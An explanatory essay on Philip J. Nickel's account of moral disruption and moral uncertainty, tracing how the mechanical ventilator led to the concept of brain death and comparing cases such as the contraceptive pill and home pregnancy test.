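# Philip J. Nickel on Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty

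## What moral disruption is, and the case of the mechanical ventilator

Moral disruption occurs when a new technology undermines the moral norms attached to a practice and no new norms clearly replace them. Robert Baker, a philosopher and historian of medical ethics, introduced the idea in *Before Bioethics* (2013), a history of American medical ethics. Philip J. Nickel, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, took it up in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (2020), published in the journal *NanoEthics*. Nickel asks whether people living through such a period are harmed by no longer knowing determinately what they owe one another. He works out two answers, one on which this kind of uncertainty always does harm and one that allows exceptions, but endorses neither. He says his purpose is to develop the topic for others, since he had found no earlier treatment of it in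 this form.

Baker writes that morally disruptive technologies "undermine established moral norms or ethical codes". Nickel, describing the situations Baker had in mind, adds the condition that no replacement clearly emerges. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, a critique of Nickel's approach, paraphrases the same passage as describing a technology that forces a change in norms. A technology that replaced one clear norm with another overnight would be disruptive on Lane's paraphrase but not on Nickel's reading.

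One of Baker's examples of moral disruption is the stethoscope. According to an essay in Public Discourse, he argues that it changed how nineteenth-century doctors perceived the fetus before quickening, the point at which a pregnant woman first feels it move. Widespread stigma and criminal penalties for abortion followed, and a strict new norm eventually emerged. Baker considers the mechanical ventilator perhaps the clearest example, and Nickel builds on it.

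### Ice deliveries and the duty of care

Baker extended the idea from commerce, where the business scholar Clayton Christensen wrote in the 1990s of "disruptive innovation", meaning innovation that upsets existing products and business models. Baker's commercial example is the refrigerator, which Lane uses to show where the analogy fails. A household that owns a refrigerator has no doubt that it can keep its food fresh without daily ice deliveries, so the ice trade ends.

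The ventilator also served a settled aim, the physician's duty to extend patients' lives. But it produced patients for whom nobody could say what that duty required. Lane attributes the ventilator's special disruptive power to this ambiguity. The scale of the change does not matter here, since the refrigerator could end a whole line of business without leaving anyone in doubt about what to do. In practice the two kinds of disruption often coincide, and Nickel expects most morally disruptive technologies to have powerful commercial effects as well.

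### How the ventilator led to brain death

A mechanical ventilator moves air through the lungs of someone who cannot breathe unaided. Early versions, in the mid-twentieth century, were the "iron lung", a pressure-controlled box that enclosed the patient, and a hand-operated pump. As physicians learned more about the lungs, they could abandon the box, automate the pump, and run it for longer without injuring the patient. By the 1960s they could keep some people with severe brain injuries alive indefinitely.

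Some of these patients had little or no brain function and appeared to be in an irreversible coma, though their hearts and lungs kept working. New York physicians swore an oath to do all they could for the sick in their charge, and the profession took this to mean preserving life. Nobody who wrote the oath had such patients in mind. According to Baker, neither physicians nor families now knew how to treat people in this state.

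Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, trace the doubt over the ten to fifteen years before the profession settled on a concept for these patients. Their account also covers a second technology, electroencephalography (EEG), which records the electrical activity of the brain and dates from the 1930s. As early as 1941, a neurologist named Schwab took readings from a patient in an emergency ward and concluded that the heartbeat was not the best indicator of the exact time of death. Over the next two decades, a larger community of researchers became convinced that EEG measurements tracked consciousness, but it was much less obvious what a flat trace meant for a patient's care. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher, describing comatose patients in 1955, recalled that "we had no language to describe them or rate them or anything", and called their examination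 chaotic.

In 1957 anesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII for guidance. At one of their international conferences, he raised the question of how to define death and said that answering it was a task for the doctor, especially the anesthesiologist. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement. One reported that doctors were entitled to use every available means to prolong a life, even after the heart had stopped, while the other reported that they could withdraw artificial means of reviving such a person. Nickel and colleagues grant that a sufficiently liberal position could permit both, but they doubt that the pope meant that.

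Transplant surgeons also had an interest in these patients, because a person on a ventilator with no brain activity still had living organs and so was a possible donor. Surgeons performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. At a Ciba Foundation symposium in 1966, participants could not agree on whether to redefine death, or on what its signs should be if they did. Some warned against redefining it solely to make transplants easier.

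In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by Henry Beecher took up these inquiries together. Its members argued over whether they were producing criteria for irreversible coma, criteria for brain death, or a new definition of death. Beecher was mainly concerned with what to do with comatose patients. Some of his colleagues also wanted criteria that would not hinder transplantation, though the committee was careful not to suggest that this was its motive. The criteria quickly became authoritative, but critics have objected ever since that the committee gave too much weight to the demand for organs and too little thought to what death is.

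This history is strong evidence that professionals were uncertain, but weaker evidence that families were. Baker asserts that families were also at a loss, which is very likely, but Nickel and colleagues draw their ventilator history from doctors, a pope and newspapers, and quote no patient's relative.

### Two ambiguities

Nickel finds two "clouds of ambiguity" in the case. One is whether the patient is alive, dead or, puzzlingly, "brain dead". According to Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, these patients were dead by the measure of unaided breathing and brain activity but alive by the measure of the heart. It was therefore unclear whether a doctor who switched off the ventilator was killing the patient or merely letting the patient die, and relatives did not know whether it was yet appropriate to mourn. "Dead" is what philosophers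 call a thick concept, one that both describes a state and carries moral consequences, so doubt about whether a patient was dead led to doubt about what to do.

The other ambiguity concerns the body's value to other people. It is unclear whether surgeons may treat organs as an interchangeable resource, whether the body has a dignity that cannot be quantified, or whether its parts can be given away or even sold. Knowing for certain that the patient is dead would not settle this, and people argued over the use of corpses long before the ventilator. Anglo-American medical schools once obtained bodies through donation, purchase and grave robbing. Nickel cites *Palenzke v. Bruning* (1900), in which an American court held that nobody could remove parts of a body and throw them into a privy vault without the parent's consent. Payment for organs also remains controversial. Nickel quotes two writers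 who describe a donated organ as a gift so extraordinary that the recipient can never reciprocate, which leaves both families bound together like creditor and debtor. He remarks that an exchange of money might release them from this bond.

With the ventilator, both ambiguities arose in the same patient. It kept organs usable in people whose status was in doubt, which made every decision about them more consequential.

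### What Nickel means by moral uncertainty

Nickel treats uncertainty as an epistemic state in which a person has insufficient reason to close a question. Moral uncertainty concerns moral questions, such as what one is obliged or permitted to do, or what one may expect of others. A feeling of doubt normally accompanies it, but either can occur without the other. A surgeon in 1960 might have felt confident about removing a kidney without having adequate grounds for that confidence, while an anxious colleague might have agonized over a question that the available reasons would settle. Nickel uses the term "grounded moral uncertainty" for cases in which someone feels uncertain in response to a real inability to settle an important moral question.

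He also distinguishes moral uncertainty from risk, which is quantifiable uncertainty. A transplant team that knows how often an operation fails is dealing with a risk. Most writing on the ethics of emerging technology concerns such risks, or future outcomes that no one knows. Nickel's subject is ignorance of norms and obligations. A physician in 1960 could have been quite sure that a patient would never wake, and sure of what would happen when the ventilator stopped, without knowing whether it was permissible to stop it. The distinction was less clear in practice, however. Nickel and colleagues list the unclear meaning of a flat EEG among the period's sources of uncertainty, and that was partly a question of medical fact.

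Philosophers often use the term "moral uncertainty" in a narrower sense. In a 2000 book, Ted Lockhart defined it as not knowing how one ought to act because different moral theories recommend different actions and one does not know which theory is correct. Nickel and colleagues do not find this in the history of the ventilator. Fisher's trouble in 1955 was that he had no words to describe his patient, and hardly that he could not choose between utilitarianism and its rivals.

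Moral uncertainty is harder to distinguish from a moral dilemma, because the two overlap. In a dilemma, a person can see each of the conflicting norms clearly and may be unsure only of how to reconcile them. Nickel's example is a family in the early years of the ventilator, deciding whether to authorize the use of a brain-dead relative's organs. If they were in a dilemma, they might recognize a duty to protect their relative's body and a duty to help a stranger who will otherwise die, and find that they could not honor both. Nickel thinks they might instead have been unable to tell whether consenting was permissible, without seeing two valid norms in conflict. Advice on how to weigh competing duties would not have helped them much, since they did not yet know which duties they had.

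### How far the norms have settled

By 2020 Nickel thought most of this uncertainty had passed. Doctors and the public, he wrote, widely accept that it is permissible to withdraw ventilation from a person who will never regain brain function and to use that person's organs, with the family's permission. These practices had "stabilized" and saved many lives. He acknowledged that families may still find their decisions difficult, and that wrenching questions remain elsewhere in transplantation, above all for poor people in a position to sell a kidney.

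American law appears to support him. The Harvard criteria have been the basis for determining brain death since 1968, and all fifty states have adopted some form of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model statute, according to *Addressing the problem of brain death misdiagnosis* (2025). The act lets doctors declare death after the "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain". But according to an essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps regulate the concentration of urine. In those cases, accepted medical practice does not match the wording of the statute.

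The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set out to revise the act in 2020. Brain death was at the center of the resulting controversy, according to Bernat (2023) in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, and Stein (2024) found the controversy still going on in *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death*. The deliberations also damaged the act's scientific basis. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on a historical article of late 2025, recounts that the act's drafters had believed brain death quickly leads to the biological death of the whole person, but it became clear that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. A neurologist writing in Scientific American complains that the debate has blocked revisions the act needs, and that the present law causes moral distress and can lead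 to long lawsuits over whether a person is alive.

Nickel's judgment was about what doctors and families may do. Most of these disputes are instead about the justification for a practice that hospitals continue to follow. The lawsuits are harder to reconcile with his view, because relatives who go to court to keep a ventilator running deny that doctors may turn it off.

A newer dispute concerns donors whom doctors declare dead because their circulation has stopped, rather than because of brain death. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons attach a pump to such a donor minutes after the declaration and restore blood flow to the organs to keep them from deteriorating. They also clamp the vessels that supply the head, to try to ensure that the donor is brain dead as well. The clamps do not always work. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant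 system, announced in *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) that it had verified reports of blood unintentionally reaching the brain, though it described these events as extremely rare. On November 6, 2026, its board approved the first national policy on the procedure, effective December 6, which requires surgeons to cut openings in the vessels as well as clamp them.

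In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, argues that declaring someone dead by circulatory criteria means that nobody will try to restart the circulation, and that the pump does exactly this. In her view, surgeons are then taking organs "from people who are no longer dead", which breaks the rule that donors must be dead first. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency overseeing the system, answers that the procedure is ethical and, if done properly, safe. He points to the shortage of organs, with more than 109,000 Americans waiting for a transplant and about twelve dying each day for lack of one. The organizations that recover organs stress, in AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), that the pump starts only after the patient's own medical team has determined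 death. Neither side proposes to give up the rule, but they disagree about whether the donor on the pump is dead, the same descriptive question the ventilator raised in the 1950s.

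## Whether moral uncertainty harms the people who live through it

Nickel's first answer is the harm account, on which the moral uncertainty that disruption causes always harms the people who undergo it. He does not number the steps of his argument, but it has four:

1. Moral disruption leaves people unable to know determinately what they owe others and what others owe them.
2. People who lack this knowledge cannot properly exercise moral agency. They also cannot form proper expectations of others or hold them to account.
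3. This inability seriously sets back their interests as moral agents.
4. A serious setback to a person's interests is a harm.

When the ventilator came into use, doctors and families both lost this knowledge, and families had no settled standard for deciding whether to trust the doctors. Halsband calls this kind of condition "normative disorientation", and Nickel compares it to losing one's sense of direction while navigating. People also become unsure how to feel about what they have done. Relatives who agreed to stop a ventilator might wonder whether to feel guilty for deciding without an adequate basis, or whether to blame the doctors who put them in that position. Later generations may judge that the relatives acted wrongly, and the relatives' own consciences may trouble them even if they deserve no blame.

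Students in an introductory ethics course can also become unsure what is right, but we do not usually think the course harms them. Nickel presumes their uncertainty is temporary and voluntary. In moral disruption, by contrast, a whole community loses its norms.

### Why the harm is not a feeling

Nickel thinks that grief, shame and the sense of betrayal are unpleasant because they respond to a harm or wrong that came first. To argue that moral uncertainty harms people because they hate uncertainty would, in his view, reverse that order. Psychologists have found that people prefer options with known chances to options whose chances they cannot estimate, a pattern known as ambiguity aversion, but Nickel does not rest his case on it. Some people tolerate uncertainty much better than others, and neither uncertainty nor harm is merely a state of mind.

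Nickel takes his notion of harm from Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law. For Feinberg, having an interest in something means having a stake in it, so that one stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he distinguishes disappointment over a personal loss from a "loss" that consists only in disappointment. A football fan who hasn't bet on the game may badly want the team to win, but usually has no stake in the result. People can also be harmed without suffering. In *Taming the Beast*, a review of Feinberg's 1984 book *Harm to Others*, Henberg gives the example of damage to a person's reputation that the person never hears about.

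Nickel says that, strictly speaking, his idea of moral disruption applies only to people who feel uncertain and to their communities. But if the harm lies in not knowing one's obligations, an overconfident surgeon in 1960 suffered it as much as an anxious one. The four steps apply to both surgeons, and none of them explains why feeling uncertain should matter.

Feinberg also had a narrower sense of harm. Cohen (2018) explains in *Harm* that Feinberg counted only setbacks that are also wrongs in deciding whether society may restrict someone's liberty. Nickel requires only a serious setback. The ventilator could therefore have harmed families even if no engineer or doctor wronged them, and the harm account does not by itself imply that anyone should have stopped its introduction.

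Feinberg's theory is less helpful on whether everyone has an interest in knowing their obligations. He argued that making someone a morally worse person harms them only if they have "an antecedent interest in being good". A contented scoundrel has no such interest, and so is not harmed by becoming worse. By the same reasoning, someone who does not care about doing right loses little by not knowing what is right, so the word "always" in the harm account is too strong. Feinberg was arguing against the view that good character is in a person's interest whether or not they want it, and Nickel does not say which view he holds. *The ethics of uncertainty for data subjects*, a chapter Nickel wrote before the 2020 paper, relies on the intuition that knowing our obligations makes us better off.

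The gap may matter little in practice, since most people who agonize over a moral question care about the answer. Even someone who doesn't care about acting morally needs to know what to expect from a doctor.

Nickel argues that several moral theories can support the harm account. On a duty-based theory, people act well by responding to duties that a community of reasonable people has settled on, and during a disruption the community has not settled on any. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can point out that someone who is unsure what is good is more likely to bring about the wrong outcome. They can also count the lack of clear standards for holding one another responsible as a harm. Virtue ethicists, who start from good character, can object when disruption makes it harder for people to deliberate and act well.

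The duty-based argument fits the harm account best. The consequentialist argument does not always show that uncertainty harms the person who is uncertain, since a confused doctor's bad decision may harm the patient but not the doctor. Virtue ethics supports the account only in some cases and is also the source of one of the objections to it.

### Rules for acting without knowing one's obligations

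Some philosophers think people can know what to do even when they do not know which moral view of their options is correct. They propose rules for deriving what one ought to do from all the plausible valuations of the options. Nickel calls such a rule a meta-principle and its result a meta-obligation. If one of these rules is right, a family in 1960 could have known its meta-obligation, and perhaps moral agency requires no more than that.

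Nickel works through an example in which a family can either withdraw ventilation or not. Each option could be permissible or impermissible, which makes four combinations. He excludes the one in which both are impermissible because he assumes the family is not in a "moral blind alley" where every action is wrong. He then applies a permissive rule that if every option is permissible in at least one remaining combination and impermissible in at least one, then every option is permissible, so the family may do either.

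His earlier chapter offers a different rule as an example, for a patient who conceals part of her medical history from a hospital. If any plausible valuation implies an obligation not to do something, one has a meta-obligation not to do it. Nickel does not apply this restrictive rule to the ventilator, but it would forbid the family both to withdraw the ventilator and to leave it running, since withdrawing is wrong on one of the three valuations and not withdrawing is wrong on another.

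| Option | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 | Valuation 3 | Permissive rule | Restrictive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw ventilation | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do not withdraw ventilation | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

The restrictive rule leads into the blind alley that Nickel excluded at the start. A defender of meta-principles could fairly reply that it is a bad rule for cases where one must do one thing or the other. But the permissive rule is not obviously right either. It ignores probability, so a doctor could follow it and switch off a ventilator while thinking it very likely that this was killing someone.

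Among the rules that use numbers, one of the best known is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. A person following it scores each option on each moral theory, weights each score by their confidence in the theory, and chooses the option with the highest total. Calvin Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) discusses the problem that a very improbable theory can dominate the total if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. A physician who is almost certain that withdrawing a ventilator is permissible might still have to keep it running, because withdrawal is an extremely grave wrong on a theory she finds barely credible.

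Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, find the dominant views too demanding and incompatible with the idea that some good acts go beyond duty. They add that these views cannot guide someone who gives some credence to a theory on which the values themselves are indeterminate. This last problem is especially awkward in a moral disruption, when people may well suspect there is no determinate answer yet. Barry and Tomlin, in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility* (2016), try to avoid some of the difficulties by evaluating sets of options rather than single options.

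Nickel's most convincing reply is that meta-obligations are more uncertain than the ordinary obligations they are supposed to stand in for, because the proposed rules contradict one another and even the philosophers who work on them have not agreed on a set. This answers anyone who thinks a family in 1960 could simply have looked up the right rule. But the reply would lose its force if a community settled on a rule and taught it to its doctors.

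He also points out that meta-principles are not part of ordinary moral practice, so people who rely on them may get no support from others. If a family stopped a ventilator because the permissive rule allowed it, relatives might think the family had killed the patient. In the earlier chapter, he says that people who do not know their obligations are more likely to get the outcome wrong, even if they follow a suitable rule and deserve no blame.

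Nickel also appeals to ambiguity aversion in both works. This is his weakest reply, because he has already argued that disliking uncertainty is not itself a harm.

His most cautious reply is that, even with a good meta-principle, people may still be worse off than if they knew their obligations. This seems right, but it requires only that people in moral uncertainty exercise their agency less well, whereas the harm account started from the claim that they "cannot" properly exercise it. A modest loss of agency is probably a serious setback when a family is deciding whether to end a relative's life support, but probably not when the decision is trivial.

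The 2022 paper suggests a further reply. Nickel and colleagues found that moral uncertainty in their historical cases had more to do with how people interpreted their situation than with choosing among options fixed in advance. A meta-principle can only be applied to a list of options and valuations. Doctors in the 1950s could list the options of withdrawing or continuing ventilation, but they were still working out whether the person on the ventilator was a patient or a corpse, and so which valuations were plausible.

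### Moral progress and deliberative virtue

Nickel himself raises two problems for the harm account, one of which concerns moral progress. If doctors were right to give up the norm of never withdrawing life support, as Nickel believes, then uncertainty helped by weakening people's attachment to it. It seems strange to say that becoming uncertain about a bad norm set back anyone's interests.

The other reason it seems strange to call moral uncertainty a harm is that it can be a mark of good character. A careful, morally serious person does not rush to an answer about a patient whose status nobody understands. Nickel thinks such uncertainty is valuable in itself, since the virtues of deliberation are among the central goods of a moral community. It is also useful, because deliberation helps societies find better ways of using new technologies.

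Either problem could arise without the other. A community might arrive at better norms without much thought, or deliberate well and end up with worse ones.

Nickel responds with the qualified harm account, which holds that moral uncertainty is harmful unless it belongs to a change for the better in a community's norms or is bound up with virtuous deliberation about a difficult situation. Nickel's example of uncertainty that fits neither exception comes from the time when pistols replaced swords in duels. Someone might have been unsure whether to take part in a pistol duel, but the new practice was not moral progress, and Nickel thinks there was no virtue in puzzling over the choice.

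He then restricts the exception for virtue. Suppose a physician in 1975 deliberated virtuously about whether to permit the withdrawal of ventilation. Her uncertainty does not seem particularly harmful. Now suppose a teenager had a motorcycle accident that same year, and the family had to decide whether to withdraw ventilation. Even if the family deliberated with just as much care and sensitivity, their uncertainty would still be harmful.

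Nickel compares the family to someone whom another person has placed in deadly danger. The victim may behave bravely, but the chance to show courage does not make the danger any less harmful. He allows that the case might be different for a professional stunt artist. The difference depends on whether people took an active part in entering the situation or had prepared for it. Physicians usually have, at least to some degree, while a family in a hospital corridor usually has not. The exception for virtue therefore does not cover many of the people for whom disruption is hardest.

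### When uncertainty stops being harmful

The exception for moral progress raises a problem because people can often tell that norms have improved only in hindsight, while uncertainty either harms them or doesn't as they live through it. Nickel does not want to say that later events change whether earlier people were harmed. For the qualified account to work, it must therefore already be true during the uncertainty that the community should abandon the old norms, even if people discover this only later.

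Such a fact would be easy to find if technological determinism were true, that is, if a technology affected a society's practices in a way that nothing else could alter. The ventilator would then have been on course to do good from the day it appeared. But Nickel doubts determinism because the same technology can develop in several ways, depending on how people frame it and build it into their practices. Philosophers of technology call this multistability. Hospitals might, for example, have kept every patient on a ventilator indefinitely, or taken organs without asking families. The arrival of the same machine might then not have been for the best.

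If a technology's course is open at first, there is not yet a fact about whether the change it brings is progress. On Nickel's timeline, moral uncertainty begins somewhat after the technology appears and eventually ends. He labels this whole period of uncertainty c and divides it into an earlier part, a, when it is not yet determinate that the change is for the better, and a later part, b, when it is. On the harm account, uncertainty is harmful throughout c, whereas on the qualified account it is harmful only during a and becomes harmless, suddenly or gradually, once it is determinate that the change is for the better.

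Nickel admits that this feature is strange, and it is stranger still from a family's point of view. He puts no dates on the periods, but suppose that the ventilator's good effects became determinate in 1968. Then a family that agonized over a relative in 1967 suffered a harm, but a family that had the same experience in 1969 did not. Neither family could have known which period it was living in.

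The case of the teenager's family makes the difficulty worse. Nickel uses it to show that virtue does not cancel harm, and most readers will agree that the uncertainty was bad for the family. But if 1975 fell within period b, the exception for progress would make that uncertainty harmless. Few people would want to check what stage the history of transplantation had reached before deciding whether the family was harmed. This is a good reason to doubt that progress removes the harm.

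### Worse off in one respect

The problem of progress may have a simpler answer. Nickel introduces the harm account as the view that disruption makes people morally worse off in one respect, and people can be worse off in one respect but better off overall. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, gives the example of someone who saves your life but breaks your leg in the process. The rescuer has done you a pro tanto harm (a harm in one respect) but has probably benefited you overall. The ventilator could likewise have done a great deal of good and still have harmed families by leaving them morally uncertain. Lane makes a similar allowance for social disruption in general.

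Nickel anticipates this answer and finds it "bizarre", because the uncertainty seems to be an improvement on the bad norm it displaced. In another of Carlson's examples, someone punches you and breaks your nose, but without the punch you would have taken a worse blow from a baseball bat. Many people would insist that the punch harmed you, and Carlson uses this case against the theory that an event harms a person overall if and only if the person would have been better off without it. If these people are right, uncertainty can also be harmful even when the alternative was worse.

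A more difficult version of the objection is that if the old norm was mistaken, people who followed it did not know their obligations before the disruption either, so uncertainty deprived them only of false confidence. One reply is that the duty to preserve life may have been adequate until the ventilator produced patients whom the duty had never covered. Another is that people who share even a mistaken norm can predict one another's conduct, trust one another and hold one another to account, and they lose these abilities when the norm breaks down.

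So the harm account can survive the problem of progress, but in a weaker form. Disruption that is "always harmful in one respect" can still leave everyone better off overall, and the setback may not be serious enough to meet Nickel's definition of harm. According to Henberg, Feinberg judged the degree of a harm by its effect on the whole network of a person's interests, not only those it first affected. Losing one's savings, for example, damages most of one's other aims but may strengthen an interest in having a persevering character.

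Little in the rest of the network would have made up for the loss to the teenager's family, because the benefits of better norms went largely to later patients and their relatives. The physician of 1975 had chosen work that involved such questions and could apply what she learned to her next patient, so her uncertainty may not have been a serious setback.

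## How technology unsettles moral concepts and practices

In his 2020 paper, Nickel asked what moral uncertainty does to people. Two years later, he and two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel, asked how new technologies cause it. They hoped the answer would also explain why some technologies change a society's morals quietly while others lead to confusion and bitter argument. They wrote less about obligations than Nickel had in 2020, and more about the concepts people use to make sense of their situation.

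### Moral routines

In *Exploring techno-moral change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) presented a theory of technomoral change, the mutual influence of technology and morality. They wanted to help people imagine, before a technology arrives, how it might alter morality, and used a pill against obesity as their example. On this theory, morality is mostly routine. People notice their moral routines only when someone breaks a norm, when two routines conflict, or when a routine cannot deal with a new problem. New technology often creates such problems, and "cool" routine then becomes the subject of "hot" ethical debate, which may or may not settle into a new routine. Swierstra (2013) points out in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* that people need established norms to judge whether a technology is desirable, but the technology may destabilize those norms.

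Nickel and colleagues doubt that a change of routine explains disruption, because routines can change without disruption. They imagine a world in which people preach chastity one year and celebrate reproductive autonomy the next, once there is a contraceptive pill. The inhabitants must break old habits, like someone who moves from the country to the city, but nobody is confused. Lane accepts the point but finds the example implausible. He suggests a different one, in which lab-grown meat ends the farming of animals for food without any moral ambiguity.

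Disruption can also occur when no routine has changed. A chip that let parents select their children's characteristics might unsettle people as soon as it became feasible, before anyone had used it, and might make them cling more fiercely to their existing values. Swierstra allows that debate may fail to produce a new routine, but Nickel and colleagues object that this could mean two very different outcomes, either a stubborn return to the old routine or a lasting impasse.

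A remaining worry is that moral change may be too fragmented to count as a move from one routine to another. When the augmented-reality device Google Glass appeared, people developed new conceptions of privacy alongside the dominant one, control over information. Such parallel conceptions become disruptive when people need a common rule but cannot find shared values to base it on.

### Baker's moral revolutions

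Robert Baker offered an account of disruptive moral change in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019). He modeled it on Thomas Kuhn's history of science, in which scientists occasionally replace the whole framework, or paradigm, they work within. A moral revolution likewise replaces a moral paradigm, while moral reform and moral drift leave it in place. For Baker, revolutions and reforms, unlike drift, also need dissidents who set out to change the prevailing morality.

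One of Baker's examples is the demand for public latrines for women in nineteenth-century Britain, which offended Victorian ideas of femininity. Nickel and colleagues object that Baker's emphasis on women's advocacy groups downplays the role of the flushing toilet. They also think he leaves out an important part of Kuhn's account. Before scientists adopt a new theory, they go through a period of insecurity because they can't solve their puzzles as expected. Baker describes a struggle between opposing interests, whereas Nickel and colleagues expect to find people perplexed about which values apply.

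Their explanation of disruption therefore relies on moral uncertainty and moral inquiry, the search for values and concepts that would resolve that uncertainty. One person may begin the inquiry, but it is usually collective, because an answer works only if others accept it. People do not know in advance what will work, so they try out answers, guided by past practice, reasoning and moral imagination. Inquiry also requires a conversation in which people could still come to agree, so a power struggle over a technology is not enough for moral disruption. Software that let cars evade emissions tests led to such struggles, but people were indignant about it rather than uncertain.

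### The pregnancy test and the pill

Besides the ventilator, Nickel and colleagues examine two reproductive technologies. The home pregnancy test came into use in the late 1970s. Until then, women who wanted medical confirmation had depended on a doctor's blood test. The early kits were complicated, and doctors feared that women would misread them. One practitioner wrote to a public health journal in 1976 asking for legislation to limit their use. With the test, many women learned of a pregnancy alone and decided what to do before telling anyone. Buying the test was less private than using it. Health officials and women's magazines associated the test with promiscuity, and many women traveled to another town to avoid being recognized in the shop.

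This is the weaker of the two cases. Much of the evidence consists of recollections that the US National Institutes of Health collected from early users. One man remembers sniffing a test his wife handed him because he did not know what it was. The doctor who wrote to the journal had a firm opinion, and most of the users quoted in the paper were relieved or grateful. The evidence shows that authority passed from doctors to women and that some people disapproved, but it rarely shows anyone unable to settle a moral question.

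The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, provides much better evidence. Adolescents agonized over whether to use it because they had to ask themselves what they thought of casual sex. At a public university in California, students and faculty were unsure whether the campus health service should provide birth control. Some physicians prescribed the pill readily, while others argued that it was not a medical treatment because women took it for social reasons. It was also unclear whether family planning clinics or ordinary physicians should have authority over it.

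Black women in America faced further questions. Slavery and coercive clinics had left many of them distrustful of birth control programs, and some of the pill's promoters had ties to the eugenics movement, which gave more reason for suspicion. Yet these women also had to resist black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

### Doubt about concepts

People in these cases were not choosing between moral theories. The philosopher Krister Bykvist defines moral uncertainty more broadly, as uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains once the empirical facts are fixed. Nickel and colleagues think that even this definition does not fit the cases, because thick concepts such as "dead" make it difficult to fix the facts first. "Pregnant" is thick in a similar way, since a couple who learn of a pregnancy earlier may take on parental responsibilities earlier.

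Sometimes people have suitable concepts but do not know which one applies. At other times they lack the concept they need. Nickel and colleagues compare this to what Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which people are at a disadvantage because they have no shared way of understanding their own experience. A thick concept can also change its meaning while people are using it, so that they misunderstand one another. In some of these cases only a new concept, such as "brain death", can reconcile them.

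Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, go further and argue that technology often affects morality through concepts. In vitro fertilization, which led to its first birth in 1978, let single people and same-sex couples have children. Advocates then used the concept of reproductive autonomy to present these options as a moral right. Concepts can also slow moral change if people interpret a new technology through familiar categories. Hopster and colleagues leave open whether every moral change involves concepts. For example, smartphones have led people to expect quick replies, which one could regard as a change in behavior alone.

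But a concept can fail without making anyone uncertain. In *What is conceptual disruption?*, Marchiori and Scharp (2024) define conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of concepts, and argue that uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the early 1990s, astronomers had no concept for planet-like objects orbiting other stars. They were quite certain that these were not planets, since a planet by definition orbited the sun, so they coined "exoplanet". In 2011, a badly attached cable made neutrinos appear to travel faster than light. Physicists were uncertain what to think, but nothing was wrong with their concepts.

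These are examples from science, where people could wait for a better word or measurement, but a doctor with a comatose patient on a ventilator had to do something in the meantime. A missing concept probably causes moral uncertainty mainly when people have to act before anyone has developed it.

### Who is uncertain, and for how long

The people who had to decide whether to use these technologies felt the uncertainty first, and their questions depended on their position. An unmarried student wondered whether to take the pill, while her doctor wondered whether prescribing it was part of medicine. Nickel and colleagues call this unevenness "differential disruption" and attribute it to who controls a technology, what expertise it requires, and which groups its users belong to. Women could ask for the pill, but there is no evidence that patients could ask for a ventilator. *Defining socially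 disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* adds that the resources people need to cope with disruption may also be unequally available.

Nickel and colleagues found that people farther from a technology's users took sides more and made less effort to answer the moral question it raised. The records of uncertainty begin some time after each technology's introduction, in some cases several years, and end while the public controversy continues. In 1975, fifteen years after the pill's approval, many country music stations refused to play Loretta Lynn's hit "The Pill". By then, the people directly concerned may have answered the question for themselves, or politics may have obscured their doubts. It is hard to tell which from the historical record, since people who are still unsure may have stopped saying so. In either case, the amount of public argument is a poor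 measure of how many people are morally uncertain.

Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that their cases come from a narrow range, and they suggest an exception to their account. Social media appear to disrupt morality by bypassing uncertainty and inquiry. Users talk within groups that share values and even a view of the facts, and these groups clash over ideology without inquiring together. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that whenever something disrupts moral behavior and routines "there is always a moment of moral uncertainty". If the exception is genuine, the account describes one common kind of disruption and cannot serve as a general definition.

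### Is disruption just healthy argument?

Lane calls this view the epistemic account and objects that it wrongly counts healthy moral inquiry as disruption. Nickel and colleagues describe making sense of a new technology as "personal, hazardous, and resource-intensive". People have a stake in the outcome, may fail to persuade anyone, and need imagination and patient listeners. Lane thinks that good moral inquiry is always like this. He draws on the philosophy of science, where Imre Lakatos held that competition between views drives progress. Karl Popper defended scientists who cling to a theory as long as possible, because otherwise nobody would discover its strengths. In ethics, Elizabeth Anderson has argued that people with nothing at stake may reason irresponsibly, because they do not have to answer to the people affected.

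The 2022 paper is open to this objection because it describes moral disruption as the process of trying to close a gap in people's concepts. If disruption is a kind of inquiry, it is hard to tell from ordinary moral life. But the same paper also treats inquiry as a response to uncertainty, and in the 2020 paper disruption begins with the loss of norms. Inquiry can be an ordinary response to disruption without making the disruption ordinary. Lane can still ask how disruptive uncertainty differs from the everyday kind. The best answer available to Nickel and colleagues is that people in a disruption lack concepts they can share with others, which is already close to Lane's own view.

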